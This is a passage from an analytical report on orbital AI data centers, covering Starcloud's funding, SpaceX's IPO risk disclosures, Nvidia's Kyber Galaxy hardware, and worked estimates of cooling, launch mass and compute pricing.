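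But SpaceX had also gone public between the two rounds. BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) credited that share offering with reviving investors' interest in space companies. Investors were already interested before the offering, since The Information reported that Starcloud was discussing another round only a month after the March one. So the August price can't show how much investors valued the work with Nvidia.

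A venture capital firm can reasonably invest at this valuation even if it agrees with most of the skeptics and expects Starcloud to fail. Suppose investors give the company a one-in-ten chance of success and think it will otherwise be worth nothing. They would break even on average if success made it worth $23 billion, ignoring the time they have to wait and any new shares it sells later.

In Nishball and colleagues' example, 16 GPUs and their satellite cost about $4.1 million at today's prices. At that price, Starcloud's entire $450 million would pay for about 1,800 GPUs in orbit, with 3.4 megawatts of power in total, or about 0.4% of Colossus 2's power.

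### SpaceX's share-offering documents

Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, US law required it to describe the risks to investors. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported on a confidential draft of its IPO filing, in which SpaceX warned that computing in orbit relied on unproven technology and might never be profitable. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted this with Musk calling the idea a "no-brainer" in January.

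General warnings of this kind are weak evidence of what a company believes. Reuters noted that they also protect the company from lawsuits, so lawyers include almost anything that could go wrong. The specific warnings in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, are more useful.

Most importantly, SpaceX wrote that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." It could launch early ones without full reuse, but more slowly and at higher cost. This supports the models in which cost parity depends on reusing the whole rocket. By then, SpaceX had flown 12 Starship test flights. The Federal Aviation Administration classed the twelfth as a mishap, and SpaceX led the investigation. SpaceX expected Starship to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026.

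SpaceX also warned that the computers would be hard to repair or upgrade, so a failed part could mean a permanent loss of capacity. It expects the satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, so the operator may have to throw away computers that still work. Critics usually worry instead that chips in orbit will become outdated.

SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that nobody had operated or tried to operate AI computing in orbit. Starcloud had trained a model there seven months earlier, and SpaceX's list of sources includes an article by Starcloud's chief executive. The statement may be correct under the prospectus's definition, which covers constellations that act as data centers.

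The same document sets out a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year. SpaceX wrote that this would mean thousands of launches and about a million tons of satellites annually, with more than 100 kilowatts of computing per ton. It carried 2,213 tons to orbit in 2025:

1,000,000 ÷ 2,213 = about 450 times as much

That 2025 figure is also well below the 3,900 tons that fully loaded Falcon 9s would have carried. SpaceX says it launches more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit, so the world total was less than about 2,800 tons. At that rate, all the world's rockets would need about 14 years to launch enough hardware to match Colossus 2 at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with 7.6 years with full loads.

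The prospectus also identifies a conflict of interest in the cost forecasts. Deutsche Bank helped manage the sale of SpaceX's shares, and a month after the company went public, the bank's analysts published the model in which SpaceX's satellites become cheaper than data centers on the ground by 2032. Banks must keep their analysts separate from the staff who win such business, and readers can check the model's assumptions, but Deutsche Bank is not a disinterested source. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and several other banks whose analysts cover Nvidia also helped sell the shares.

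SpaceX's AI spending has so far gone mainly to infrastructure on Earth. Capital spending in its AI business was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026). It had no AI satellites in service, so nearly all of this money must have paid for chips and data centers on the ground.

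### From the Space-1 module to Kyber Galaxy

On August 24, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceX planned to base its first Starmind satellite on an adapted Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia gave no launch date, but in a post the same day Musk promised a launch in the fourth quarter of 2027 and "significant scale in 2028" (quoted in OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*). SpaceX had said in its June prospectus that deployment could begin "as early as 2028."

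Nvidia named the system Kyber Galaxy on December 1. It differs from the Space-1 module mainly in size.

| | Space-1 module | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 16, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| GPUs | Not stated; four in the keynote image | 72 |
| General-purpose processors | Not stated; two in the keynote image | 36 |
| Weight | Not stated | About half a ton |
| Cooling | Unsolved, according to Huang | Liquid loops and radiators that unfold |
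| Named user | Aetherflux endorsed it; Starcloud later worked on it | SpaceX |
| Date | 2027, according to Nvidia's Chen Su | Late 2027, according to Musk |

Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's large-scale computing business, said Kyber Galaxy was about a third the size and weight of the ground version, TechSpot reported. Nvidia removed the cables and added protection against radiation, including a way to recover when a particle flips a bit in memory. If Kyber Galaxy weighs half a ton and the ground version three times as much, the redesign saves about a ton per satellite. At Deutsche Bank's 2029 estimate of $398 per kilogram, that would cut launch costs by about $400,000. TechSpot noted that the half-ton figure may not include the radiators and solar panels.

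Starcloud's August statement is the latest public sign of work on the Space-1 module, which Nvidia's product page no longer lists. Nvidia may have dropped the module or merged it into Kyber Galaxy. The difference matters to small companies such as Orbital, which planned to launch Space-1 GPUs in April 2027, because a small test satellite could not power Kyber Galaxy's 72 GPUs. Nvidia says it will work with SpaceX to produce a reference design that other space companies can build on, but it has not announced a smaller version of Kyber Galaxy.

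### Whether the satellite can cool it

Nvidia has not disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy draws, but SpaceX has described the satellite that would carry it. Musk presented the AI1 design on June 8 with a 70-meter wingspan and 150 kilowatts of peak computing power, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Elon Musk unveils AI1 satellite design to power SpaceX's orbital data centers* (2026). By July he had raised the power figures to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, with help from batteries, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute*. BASENOR also reports that each satellite would have 110 square meters of radiator and that a Starship would carry 30 to 50 satellites.

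If both sides of the radiator shed heat, 110 square meters of panel gives 220 square meters of surface. Using Turyshev's allowances for imperfect surfaces and for heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth, the temperature needed to shed 160 kilowatts is:

T⁴ = (160,000 ÷ 220 + 150) ÷ (0.765 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)

T = 377 K, or 104 °C

That is hotter than the 97 °C at which Musk says GPUs are designed to run, so this radiator could not cool them. At 120 kilowatts, the average power given in earlier descriptions of AI1, the radiator would need to reach only about 83 °C. SpaceX may have enlarged the radiator since June, and Turyshev's allowances may be too cautious for a panel that stays edge-on to the Sun. If neither is true, the satellite would have to run its computers below the advertised power.

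The launch figures also give a rough upper limit on each satellite's weight. If Starship carries 100 tons and each launch holds 30 to 50 satellites, each one can weigh at most 2 to 3.3 tons. At 160 kilowatts per satellite, that is 12.5 to 21 kilograms per kilowatt, which is lighter than Turyshev's designs but heavier than SpaceX's long-term goal of less than 10. SpaceX has not yet shown that a satellite this light can work.

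### What is still only a plan

Nobody has flown Kyber Galaxy, an AI1 satellite or the Space-1 module. SpaceX has FCC permission to launch its constellation, but Starship was still making test flights in mid-November. BASENOR reported that SpaceX was aiming to launch prototypes in early 2027, before the commercial satellites. Nvidia says in its December release, as it did in its March release, that it will offer features on a "when-and-if-available basis".

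The two companies have not published an order that states the number of systems and the price. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. SpaceX designed AI1 to accept processors from different suppliers and wants to make its own through Terafab, a chip manufacturing project with Tesla and Intel.

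Two large competitors are at a similar stage. Google plans to launch two test satellites with Planet Labs by early 2027 for Project Suncatcher, using its own TPUs. It has also invested in Muon Space, a satellite manufacturer that raised $250 million the day before Starcloud announced the same amount, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review August 2026* (2026). Google can pay for a long experiment out of its other businesses, so its plan to launch two test satellites is weak evidence of whether it expects data centers in orbit to be cheap.

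Blue Origin's Project Sunrise has made less visible progress. Its March application to the FCC shows that the company wants the option of building a constellation, but an application costs very little compared with satellites. Blue Origin has its own large rocket, New Glenn, so it could avoid depending on SpaceX for launches.

### Customers and suppliers

Much of the industry's support for Starcloud comes from companies that sell the kinds of parts it needs. Nvidia, which sells GPUs, and Cisco, which sells networking equipment, both invested in August. Monolithic Power Systems, which makes power-management chips, invested in March. These companies could profit from sales to Starcloud even if their shares in it did poorly. For example, if a supplier invested $50 million and Starcloud spent half of that on the supplier's products, the supplier would get $25 million back as revenue.

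Benchmark, EQT and Manhattan West, the investment firms that led the two rounds, are more independent because they don't sell chips. Their money is evidence that some professional investors think Starcloud could become valuable, but not that anyone wants to buy computing in orbit.

There are fewer signs of demand from customers. Particle.news named Crusoe, which builds data centers on the ground, as an early customer for Starcloud-2, but gave no price or quantity. Crusoe may only want to test the service. Planet Labs is a better example of demand because it uses Nvidia's chips in a business that already sells satellite images. But its customers pay for faster information about the Earth, which a cheaper chatbot service would not provide.

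SpaceX is the largest potential buyer of Nvidia's orbital hardware. But Nvidia owns shares in the company, and SpaceX could use the satellites for its own Grok models, so its plans aren't evidence of what outside customers would pay.

SpaceX does have a very large outside customer on the ground. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus sites. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's payments at the full rate would be about half of that. SpaceX would need about 4,500 satellites, with 72 GPUs each, to supply as many GPUs from orbit as Anthropic is renting.

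The agreement also gives a rough market price for computing:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27 per GPU-hour

The price includes storage and networking, and the GPUs are not all the same model, so it is only roughly comparable with Nishball and colleagues' costs. They estimated $2.49 per GPU-hour on the ground and $10.91 in orbit. Anthropic is paying about twice their estimate of the ground cost, which is strong evidence that computing is scarce. But an orbital operator with the 2026 costs they estimated would lose more than $5 on every GPU-hour sold at the price Anthropic pays.
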